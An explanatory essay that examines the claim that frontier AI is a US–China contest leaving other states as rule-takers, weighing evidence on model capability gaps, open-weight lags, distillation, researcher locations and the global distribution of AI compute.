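# The argument that frontier AI is a two-player contest leaving other states as rule-takers

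## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

According to the two-player argument, only the United States and China can build the most capable AI systems, so every other state must accept terms set by those two governments or by companies based in the two countries. Versions of the argument go back at least to 2017. A venture capitalist, a bank, a historian and several think-tank researchers have since put forward all or part of it, and in 2026 it framed much of the debate over what Europe, India or Japan should do about AI.

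A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier lab is a company or institute that trains such models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best-known American ones. Compute is the computing power needed to train models and run them for customers, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Hyperscalers are the few companies that own very large data centres, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A middle power, in this debate, is a state with substantial wealth and administrative capacity but no frontier lab of its own, such as France, India or the United Kingdom. A rule-taker is a state that must accept rules or terms it had no effective part in setting.

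### From data to compute

Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, gave an early version of the argument in *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a New York Times opinion piece from June 2017. He predicted that most of the money from AI would go to the United States and China, because strong AI companies get stronger. A company with more data makes a better product, which brings in more data, and the data also attract talent that improves the product further. Seven American and Chinese companies, he wrote, were already taking over consumer internet markets abroad. He expected governments elsewhere to face mass unemployment with no AI profits to tax. The only option he saw for them was to negotiate with whichever country supplied most of their AI software and become its "economic dependent", receiving welfare subsidies while the supplier's companies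 kept profiting from the dependent country's citizens.

Lee's book *AI Superpowers* (2018) widened this into a forecast about world order. Chandler (2018) summarized it for Fortune in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, writing that China would overtake the United States within a decade and that the two would force smaller countries to line up behind them in rival blocs. Lee thought the differences between the two would be small compared with their lead over everyone else, who would "be left to pick up the scraps". The *About the Book* page on the book's website describes a "duopoly in AI". *The list of countries that will benefit from the AI revolution*, published by Quartz, included only two countries that Lee considered well placed.

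Lee's conclusion has held up better than the mechanism he gave for it. He thought data was the scarce resource and that brilliant researchers mattered less and less, because AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation in which engineers need only be competent. The software he described in 2017 made narrow decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and he saw no known path from there to general intelligence. Writers in 2026 argue nearly the opposite. They focus on top researchers, chips and capital, and data has become something a middle power might bargain with. A sympathetic reader could take the conclusion's survival as a sign that several separate forces push towards concentration, while a sceptic may wonder whether the conclusion came before the reasons. Either way, the present mechanism needs its own evidence, because support for Lee's does not carry over to it.

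In the years between, the rivalry became American policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes much of this to the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In 2021 the commission called for more federal research money and tighter export controls (laws that require a government licence before a technology may go to foreigners) on chipmaking equipment. Other states hardly had a role in that story. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht complained in July 2025 that they were not paying attention. He accepted that policy in the places that build AI has outsized leverage over the whole world. But he thought middle powers had "(some) agency", because a superpower's strategy suffers if it drives useful partners to its rival. He saw very little agency for low-income countries.

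### "The AI Divide"

Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) gave the fullest statement of the argument in *The AI Divide*, published in Foreign Affairs on 10 February 2026. Both work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They open with the unqualified claim that the United States and China will control the future of AI, and support it with three figures. By their count, 70 percent of the leading machine learning researchers work in the two countries, which also hold 90 percent of the world's compute and draw more than twice as much AI investment as all other states together. All three figures still need testing. Colin Kahl, writing in Foreign Affairs a month earlier, gave American firms roughly 70 percent of compute and Chinese firms about 10 percent, for a combined share of about 80 percent.

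Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that in earlier technological revolutions, countries behind the leaders could adopt new capabilities gradually and catch up. They expect AI to be different because of a circle like Lee's, with compute in place of data. Compute lets a country's companies train better models, better models attract users, users bring revenue, and revenue buys more compute. They see a milder form of this pattern in the internet, whose gains Europe largely failed to capture. They say the result for everyone else could be "technological vassalage".

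Middle powers, in this usage, are states with capable governments and sizeable economies but too little scale, money, energy and compute to build a frontier system alone. If that inability is part of the definition, the claim that middle powers cannot build a frontier model alone is true but uninformative. Defining them instead as states without a frontier lab leaves open whether they are unable to build a frontier model or have so far not tried hard enough.

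Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that these states face three problems. Their access to frontier AI depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing. They suffer the disruption (lost jobs, AI-assisted crime, better-armed adversaries) whether or not they share the benefits. And they lack the leverage to influence how the technology develops. A country can store oil or weapons against an embargo, but it cannot stockpile AI capability, because each query to a frontier system runs on infrastructure that a handful of American firms control and that the American government can order them to close. Winter-Levy and Leicht concede that a cut-off today would do limited damage, since few hospitals, power grids or armies need frontier AI to function, but they expect the damage to grow as dependence deepens.

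Proponents also think the usual remedies don't solve the problem. A government can pay for data centres at home and run foreign models in them, but the models fall behind without updates from the supplier, and the chips come from supply chains under American control. It can also back a national developer, as France has with Mistral and Canada with Cohere, but those companies' models remain less capable than the American and Chinese ones, and serious users will prefer the best models.

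About half the essay discusses how middle powers might avoid becoming rule-takers. A middle power can ally closely with one of the two great powers, as Britain appears to be doing, or play them against each other, as Malaysia does. It can also attempt real technological sovereignty, which France says it wants but lacks the energy, compute and talent to achieve. In every case it also needs an economic niche that the great powers cannot easily replace. The best example is ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines every advanced chip factory needs. They write that how well any of this works depends "above all" on how much better frontier systems are than the second best and on whether imitators can keep trailing the frontier by a year or so, and they do not claim to know either.

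Three days later, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in a different race, adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. One of them was also one of the two people who had warned of vassalage.

### The argument spreads

In May 2026, JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, written for the bank's corporate clients, listed among its key takeaways that AI is "fundamentally a two-country race". The bank's analysts focus mostly on which country is ahead. They credit the United States with a meaningful overall lead, though a narrower and more fragile one than people commonly assume. In their account, the United States is betting that the most capable models bring lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting on wide adoption, low prices and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.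 If China's bet is the better one, being unable to reach the frontier matters less for other countries, though the bank does not draw out this implication for the two-player argument.

In June, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, though it later lifted the restriction. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), published in September, cites the episode as proof that the risk of losing access is real. The paper accepts most of the two-player argument's premises: no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole of AI, from chips to applications, and those who build the leading models and own the compute will shape the terms on which others take part. But it disputes the conclusion, arguing that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, talent and industrial strength to keep a real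 choice.

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt (2026) went furthest, in an essay on AI empires for Foreign Affairs in October. Niall Ferguson is a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, Lisa Klaassen is a doctoral candidate at Oxford, and Schmidt chaired the 2021 commission. They argue that Beijing and Washington rule over knowledge itself and are setting the terms for all future scientific and intellectual progress. In their view, the two don't need to build alliances or apply pressure, because any country that wants advanced AI becomes dependent on them anyway. They mainly compare this with nineteenth-century Britain, whose power came less from its territory than from its control of the coaling stations, canals, telegraph cables and sterling that world trade depended on. They see chips, minerals and models as today's equivalents, and argue that the imperial centre can grant or cut off access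 to each.

Their reservations concern the two leading powers more than the states under them. They suspect that the outcome will depend on who can keep paying for the contest, because empires more often exhaust themselves than fall to a challenger. They write much less about what the other states might do in the meantime. The economist Watt, in an otherwise appreciative reply, noticed that they barely mention Europe.

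Two columns in November brought the argument to a wider public. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026), an essay for TIME, ran under the statement that countries outside the contest have "little say" in how AI is built, tested and governed. Gideon Rachman's *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), in The Straits Times, followed a summit of the American, Chinese and Russian presidents in Shenzhen. Rachman's premise is that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make their problems worse.

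### The argument step by step

These authors differ in emphasis, and few of them set out every premise. Assembled from their work, the argument runs as follows.

1. The frontier labs are in two countries. American and Chinese companies train all the models at the frontier, and developers elsewhere, such as Mistral and Cohere, are behind and not closing the gap.
2. The compute is in the same two countries, or belongs to their companies. A lab without it can neither train a frontier model nor serve one to many customers.
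3. The cost exceeds other states' budgets. Brookings expects five American companies to make capital investments of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI, and thinks no coalition of middle powers could come near that.
4. The two countries control chip design. American firms, Nvidia above all, design the most advanced AI chips, and China is developing its own, so even a state that can pay for a data centre must fill it with chips that somebody else's government may withhold.
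5. Early leads compound. Revenue from today's models pays for tomorrow's compute, so late starters fall further behind.
6. Whoever builds the technology sets its terms.

Therefore the other states are rule-takers.

The first four steps describe the present, and figures can confirm or refute them. The claim that leads compound makes the argument a forecast. Without it, those steps would cause little worry, because many industries began in one or two countries and then spread. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt make a stronger claim, that a country without a minimum of energy, capital and compute cannot compete at all. Such a threshold would keep latecomers out even if the leaders' advantage stopped growing, as long as the threshold did not fall.

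The step about cost compares the spending of private companies with the budgets of governments. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that Washington put about $3.3 billion into AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI had exceeded $109 billion in 2024. By that measure the American state is not paying for frontier AI either. American companies and capital markets are, so the fair question about France or Japan is whether it could have such companies and markets too.

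The last step is the most important and the least supported, because "terms" can mean two things. It can mean the terms of supply, which are a model's price, who may buy it and which requests it will refuse. The company selling access sets these, and its government can overrule it on any of them. "Terms" can also mean the laws on how hospitals, employers or police forces may use the model, which are made in the country where they work. To get from the first five steps to "rule-takers", one has to show that control over supply also brings control over these laws. Perhaps it does, if the supplier can threaten to leave or a government fears losing access, but the double meaning of "terms" makes it easy to miss that this needs an argument.

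### Three conclusions that often travel together

The phrase "rule-taker" covers at least three separate claims: that other states cannot build frontier models, that they cannot count on access to them, and that they cannot shape the rules. A state without a lab may still have secure access because the supplier needs something from it. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, which the United States cannot quickly replace. A state with poor access may still pass laws that foreign companies obey so they can keep selling there. Training a frontier model would not by itself give a country influence over rules made elsewhere.

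The 2026 authors mostly agree on building, with qualifications that are often lost when others repeat their claims. Winter-Levy and Leicht say that middle powers cannot build frontier systems "on their own", which leaves joint projects open. Brookings says that no single middle power can match the leaders across all of AI; it recommends pooling major training runs but does not expect parity even then. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt treat the exclusion as close to absolute. Tugendhat and Ahlberg, in *The Two Empires of AI*, use this conclusion to establish all three, by defining sovereignty as the ability to design, train, operate and secure advanced models oneself. That definition settles most of the dispute in advance, because even a country with guaranteed access and strong laws counts as dependent.

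The early and later versions of the argument differ on whether other states risk losing access to AI. Lee expected the two powers to keep selling it, since that was how they would get rich, and the dependence he foresaw was fiscal. For the Carnegie authors the possibility of a cut-off is central, and the events of June made them more explicit about it. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil (2026) state that much of the world depends on "the whims of the U.S. government" for frontier AI, whereas "The AI Divide" had named both Washington and Beijing. They call the gap between the best systems and open or cheaper alternatives the frontier premium, and combine it with the speed of progress to describe four possible futures. If progress is fast and the premium is large, Washington has both the motive and the means to ration access,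 and the world splits into haves and have-nots. If the premium is small, a country that loses the best model can use the next one down.

Fewer writers argue at length for the claim about rules than for the argument's other claims. Vashistha makes it about how AI is built, tested and governed. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt extend it to the terms of scientific progress, though they mostly describe control over supply. Winter-Levy and Leicht write that the middle powers' regulatory input "carries scant weight" with the companies and governments driving the technology, and that these states have limited policy options even at home. This is in slight tension with Leicht's 2025 piece, in which he thought that countries without frontier systems matter greatly for what AI does to people's lives. Brookings takes a middle position, that the builders will shape the terms and the task for everyone else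 is to keep dependence from becoming subordination.

The word "vassalage" comes from "The AI Divide", which uses it to describe where the middle powers are heading on their current course. The paper also says that "enduring marginalization is not inevitable", and names what would change that course: continued access to frontier models, and a niche that the great powers cannot do without. Its outlook is not especially hopeful. It says the middle powers' leverage rests on assets these countries "have not yet secured and could easily squander".

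## Are the most capable models built only in the United States and China?

The first step of the argument is correct for the very best models. American companies have held the top score on the main capability index since 2023, Chinese companies are some months behind, and companies elsewhere are further back. But "frontier" can mean the single best model, the best dozen, or everything above a legal threshold, and the number of countries included changes with the definition. The fifth step, that early leads compound, depends just as much on what one measures.

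### Notable models and the 10^26 line

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has the broadest count. It uses a database of notable models from Epoch AI, a research group that selects entries by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation. In 2025 the United States produced 50 such models, China 30 and South Korea five, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each. LG AI Research, part of the Korean electronics group, produced four, as many as DeepSeek and one more than Meta.

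South Korea's third place is little evidence of how close it is to the frontier. The list counts a modest model with an interesting technique and the best model in the world as one entry each, so it shows where people do noticeable work, most of which is some way from the top. Trends in the count are also hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that China's total had doubled from 15 in a year, probably by comparing the new figure with the previous edition's. But Epoch keeps adding older models to its database, and Stanford's updated series shows that every major region released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024.

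*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test because it studies places without a frontier developer. The test comes from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps). Published estimates at the end of July 2026 put Mistral's and Cohere's models below that threshold, so France and Canada counted as middle powers. Mistral had not yet released the weights of Large 4, its biggest model.

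This threshold also excludes companies that are widely regarded as frontier labs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train V4-Pro, its flagship of April 2026, which is about a tenth of California's threshold. Epoch's estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 1.5 × 10^25. Even OpenAI's GPT-5 falls below the threshold, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, while xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 exceed it. Several of these estimates are rough, and Epoch has none for many recent American models. Still, anyone who uses 10^26 to exclude Mistral from the frontier has to explain why they include DeepSeek.

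Total training compute is also a weak guide to where the most capable models are built. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* sums Epoch's training compute estimates by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the total. But one Grok 4 counts as much in that total as fifty DeepSeek V4-Pros, so the total shows who runs the largest training runs but not who gets the best results from them.

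### The models of autumn 2026 on one scale

Test scores are a better guide. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines models' results on nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that version 5.0 gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and consists mostly of English text tasks. In the table below, the first score is from the firm's November 2026 page "Claude Fable 5.2 (max)", and the other three are from its "Kimi", "Mistral" and "Cohere" pages.

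| Model | Company | Country | Intelligence Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | United States | 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 46 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 |
| Command A+ | Cohere | Canada | 6 |

The American model scores 19 points above the Chinese one, which scores 20 points above the French one. The gaps are nearly equal, so limiting the frontier to two players is a choice. The argument for including China but not France is that Chinese companies compete with American ones for the places just below the top. In late November, Artificial Analysis compared fifteen prominent models in six professional fields, from law to engineering. All fifteen were American or Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max placed between tenth and twelfth in every field, behind models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta but ahead of xAI's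 Grok 4.7. Artificial Analysis chose which models to show, so a model's absence doesn't prove it is weak, but Mistral's score of 26 leaves little doubt that its model is weaker.

Mistral Large 4's overall score of 26 varies widely by area. In Raschka's breakdown, it gets about 41 for knowledge work and 32 for general ability, but 19 for coding and 13 for science, the two areas where a lab would most want help from its own model. Mistral's next-best family, Medium 3.5, scores 5 on the same version of the index. The rise from 5 to 26 is some evidence against the claim that developers outside the United States and China are not making progress, though the leaders were improving too.

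Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) presents Mistral as Europe's best answer to the American and Chinese companies, and describes South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as having "top-tier" models. Neither country has a model among the fifteen above, so the description is hard to support if those are the top tier. Cohere's very low score partly reflects its different aim, which is to sell systems that companies can run privately to keep sensitive data in-house. Its deal with the German developer Aleph Alpha was a bid for European customers who want independence from American suppliers. This may be a good business, but it doesn't make Canada a third player at the frontier.

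### How far behind is China?

Stanford HAI reports that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed", based on scores from the Arena leaderboard. Arena users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and a formula like the one used for chess ratings turns the votes into scores. In March 2026 the highest-scoring American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, 2.7 percent more than the 1,464 points of the highest-scoring Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

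Expressing the gap as a percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 from both scores would make the same gap 8 percent. Under the usual chess rating formula, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons. The top American score was 1,405 in February 2025 and rose 98 points in thirteen months. At that rate, 39 points is about five months of progress, so the "closed" gap and the lag of several months are much the same finding in different units.

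Stanford HAI cites research by Singh and colleagues suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform, because companies with more Arena data can tune their models to what its voters like.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses no voters and instead puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model of capability C will score about 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a benchmark, where D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, so it can include models that have not taken every test. For each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, it took the best Chinese model and worked out how long ago the leading American model had been no better. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four months to fourteen, with the longest lag in May 2024, when a Chinese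 model first passed GPT-4.

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and for a few weeks China seemed to have caught up. Artificial Analysis placed it third in the world on the version of its index then in use. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent blogger scaling01 (2026) measured K3's lag as 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. The first index gave 58 percent of its weight to agent work and short coding tasks, where K3 was strong. The ECI takes account of how hard each benchmark is, and on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Someone choosing a coding assistant could reasonably prefer the first estimate, but the second is better for judging who has the most capable models in general.

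All these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower will need longer than that to reach today's frontier if it is improving more slowly, so a lab that is five months behind will not necessarily get there in five months. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot, on its own trend, would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late December 2026, and that the trend for Chinese labs as a whole would reach it in March 2027. Those dates are eight and a half and eleven months after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. Both estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the trends continue.

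scaling01 also suspected that K3 looked so good because American labs were holding back their strongest models while the rules for releasing them were uncertain. The autumn fits this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new generations, and K3's successor now ranks tenth at best among the models Artificial Analysis compares, though the firm has also changed its tests since July. Any gap between released models depends in part on what the leaders have chosen to release.

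K3 was further behind the frontier on hacking tests than in its index scores. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the British and American government testing institutes gave it 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used browser engine. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for about twenty of the 41. In a simulated company network with 32 steps between entry and goal, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from those models.

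Lags for the other countries are harder to find, but the same methods give rough estimates. On Arena, Mistral's best model had 1,416 points in March 2026, just above the leading American model's score in February 2025, so it was about a year behind. It was also only eight points behind DeepSeek, though Chinese labs differ among themselves. On the ECI, Mistral Medium 3 scored 135 in May 2025. American models had passed that level between June and September 2024, eight to eleven months earlier. The Emirates' Falcon-40B scored 104 in May 2023, when GPT-4 already scored 126. The Gulf's later models may well be closer, but no comparable measurement puts Falcon's successors or LG's models near the front.

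### Open models and distillation

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between the two countries closely resembles the gap between open and closed models, as Epoch AI observes. In April 2026 the three best open-weight models came from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Anyone can download these models, so how far they trail closed ones matters to every other state.

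Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by four months in the first five months of 2026, using a lenient test under which an open model has caught up once it is not clearly worse. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average difference was 8 ECI points, or nearly seven months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimated 3.4 months in June, using the Artificial Analysis index. For hacking skills, the British institute estimated four to seven months, Semafor reported in August in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave six to seven months for the same skills in October. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

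The true gap is probably towards the upper end of these figures. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public tests. Its index also leaves out closed labs' unreleased models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models are generally more robust than open ones with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks miss. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more impressed by open models in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They think nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM 5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Both views can be right, because an open model may be good enough for a great deal of paid work and still be half a year behind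 the best models.

Chinese labs stay this close with fewer chips partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has several times reported tracing large-scale distillation attempts to Chinese labs. People disagree about how much these labs gain from it. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an unnamed American official who says Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several. scaling01 looked for traces of distillation in the data and noticed that Chinese labs have been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about the autumn of 2025. But the faster improvement could have several other causes, including that followers have an easier task because the leaders have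 already shown which directions work.

If distillation matters a great deal, it both supports and weakens the two-player argument. A lab that learns from its rivals' outputs depends on those rivals, which makes China look less like an independent second player and more like a very good follower. If the leaders stop selling their best models, that lab loses its source. But labs in Seoul or Paris could use distillation too, subject to OpenAI and Anthropic terms of service written to prevent it, or they could learn from open-weight Chinese models instead. Distillation can bring such a lab closer to the frontier without repeating all of the leader's research, though it is less clear how it could put any lab in the lead.

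### London researchers, American models

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its owner is in California. Epoch lists the lab's countries as the United States and the United Kingdom in the table behind its comparison of the United States and China, but lists only the United States in the table behind its comparison of open and closed models. When DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it had the highest ECI score of any model up to then. Under the first labelling, that model was partly British, although the text beside the same table credits every frontier model since 2023 to the United States. Stanford's count gives Britain one notable model for 2025 and puts DeepMind's research under Google, which had twelve.

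Which label is right depends on what the premise is meant to support. If the claim is that other countries lack the people to build a frontier model, DeepMind is strong evidence against it, because it does much of that work in London. If the claim is about control, headquarters and ownership matter more. The American government can give orders to Google, while a British prime minister who wanted Gemini on special terms would have to ask an American company.

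The same confusion affects Winter-Levy and Leicht's figure of 70 percent for the share of leading machine learning researchers working in the two countries. It depends on who counts as leading, and it records where people work, not where their employer is based. Researchers at DeepMind in London fall outside the 70 percent, though the models they work on usually count as American. Taken at face value, the figure also leaves 30 percent of leading researchers in the rest of the world, which has almost none of the best models on the scores above. A shortage of talent therefore can't be the main reason that other countries have no frontier lab. scaling01, who is not enthusiastic about European AI, thinks Europe has both the money and the talent but has shown no serious interest in competing.

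Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. The United States still has more of them than any other country, and a smaller inflow takes years to change the total. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head. The drop in moves to the United States is one of the few trends that favour middle powers trying to recruit researchers or keep their graduates at home.

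### Do leads compound?

If compute and revenue reinforce each other as Winter-Levy and Leicht describe, the leaders should tend to stay ahead, and gaps should widen.

The lead has changed hands often among individual labs. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that no model since has led for as long. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Some of these changes were between models from the same company, but Globaia, which displays Epoch's data, counts 12 occasions on which the record passed from one lab to another.

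New entrants have done well too. xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral all started in 2023. By March 2026 xAI was second on Arena, eight points behind first place, and DeepSeek and Moonshot had each spent time near the top. Mistral had early success. Stanford names its Mixtral among the models that brought open systems nearly level with closed ones by August 2024, but Chinese labs have since passed Mistral by a wide margin. Because all four companies started in the same year, the difference must come from Mistral's resources, above all capital and compute. That is bad news for other states, but it is a different obstacle from the one the compounding premise describes, and more money could remove it.

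The trend in China's lag behind the United States depends on whether it is measured in time or in capability. The lag shrank from fourteen months in 2024 to around five in mid-2026. But Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. A seven-month lag is about 8 points at the current pace, compared with about 4 at the earlier pace. A follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the capability gap grows, and the capability gap is what matters to someone choosing between two models today.

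Closed models' lead over open ones has recently grown slightly. On Arena, it fell from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, then rose to 49 by March 2026. Epoch's average lag for open models was four months in early 2026, compared with three from 2023 to October 2025. These changes are small relative to the noise in the measurements, and the gap seems to open and close with each round of releases rather than widen steadily.

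Trend lines by scaling01 project that Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. Interconnects expects money to decide whether Chinese labs keep up. It predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese open-weight labs would be the first to run short of funds, perhaps before the end of the year, and that the shortage would affect their models three to nine months later. That would be the best evidence so far that capability depends on revenue. If Chinese labs instead keep pace for another year on much smaller budgets, capability depends less on revenue than the two-player argument requires.

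In a newer version of the compounding argument, the advantage comes from AI itself. A lab with the best model can use it to design the next one, so its lead grows with each model without waiting for customers. The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered at the end of November in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini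 releases* (2026).

The October report rests on measurements and the November remark on an executive's judgement, which is a reason to give the report more weight. But the report covers the period before the latest models. The ECI record rose from 160 in June, with Anthropic's Fable 5, to 174 in November, a gain that would have taken a year at the trend since 2024. More compute could explain such a jump, as could AI doing more of the research or labs releasing models they had been holding back. These explanations have different consequences for everyone else. A state short of compute could in principle buy more. It could also rent the models that speed up research, as long as the labs sell access to them. Outsiders would be unable to buy the same advantage in research only if the leaders kept their best research models for their own use.

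## Who holds the world's computing power?

The second step of the argument concerns compute. Winter-Levy and Leicht say the United States and China have 90 percent of it. This matches an Epoch AI estimate for May 2025, in which the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI clusters (groups of chips connected to work on one job) and China had 15 percent. Epoch has since published an estimate of who owns the chips and another of which countries received them. All three estimates put the American share above 70 percent, but they differ on the shares of China and other countries.

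| What Epoch AI counts | Date | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where clusters stand | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Where chips went | since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Who owns the chips | end of 2025 | 71%, five hyperscalers only | just over 5% | about 24%, much of it American |

The claim of heavy concentration is therefore well supported, but the 90 percent figure is both the highest and the oldest available. In the newest figure, the two countries have about 82 percent. This leaves about 18 percent for other states, nearly double the 10 percent left under the oldest figure.

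Epoch AI usually measures compute in H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit does not account for memory, networking or software, so two clusters with the same score can perform quite differently in practice.

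### Three ways to count

Epoch compiled a list of computing clusters from company announcements and press reports, recording each one's location, owner and degree of certainty. When a company has not published its chip count, Epoch often estimates it from the site's power supply. Germany, Japan and France, long strong in traditional supercomputing, have only marginal roles on this list. The list leaves out sites its compilers have not heard of, and they hear less about China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data up to July 2025, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Even so, this is the measure on which China does best. The list is also out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so most of today's compute was sold after the May 2025 snapshot.

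Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers, all American, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total, roughly five million H100-equivalents, most of them its own TPU chips. Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share has been falling. Epoch estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have delivered, mainly from their reported revenue, and then divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and information about large data centres.

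The companies that own computing power are often not the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch credits it to the cloud companies they rent from. Epoch's ownership data also don't cover location, so a Microsoft data centre in Sweden counts only as Microsoft's. The 24 percent left over after the hyperscalers and the Chinese companies includes American firms such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, so it doesn't measure the share held by other countries.

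The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, uses customs records to track where chips go. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so these records show which countries receive them, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI then adds the chips that China makes for itself. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, puts the United States' share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent. In the first half of 2026, the American share was 78 percent. China's share would be about 18 percent by number of chips, but many of its chips are weak, partly because of American export controls.

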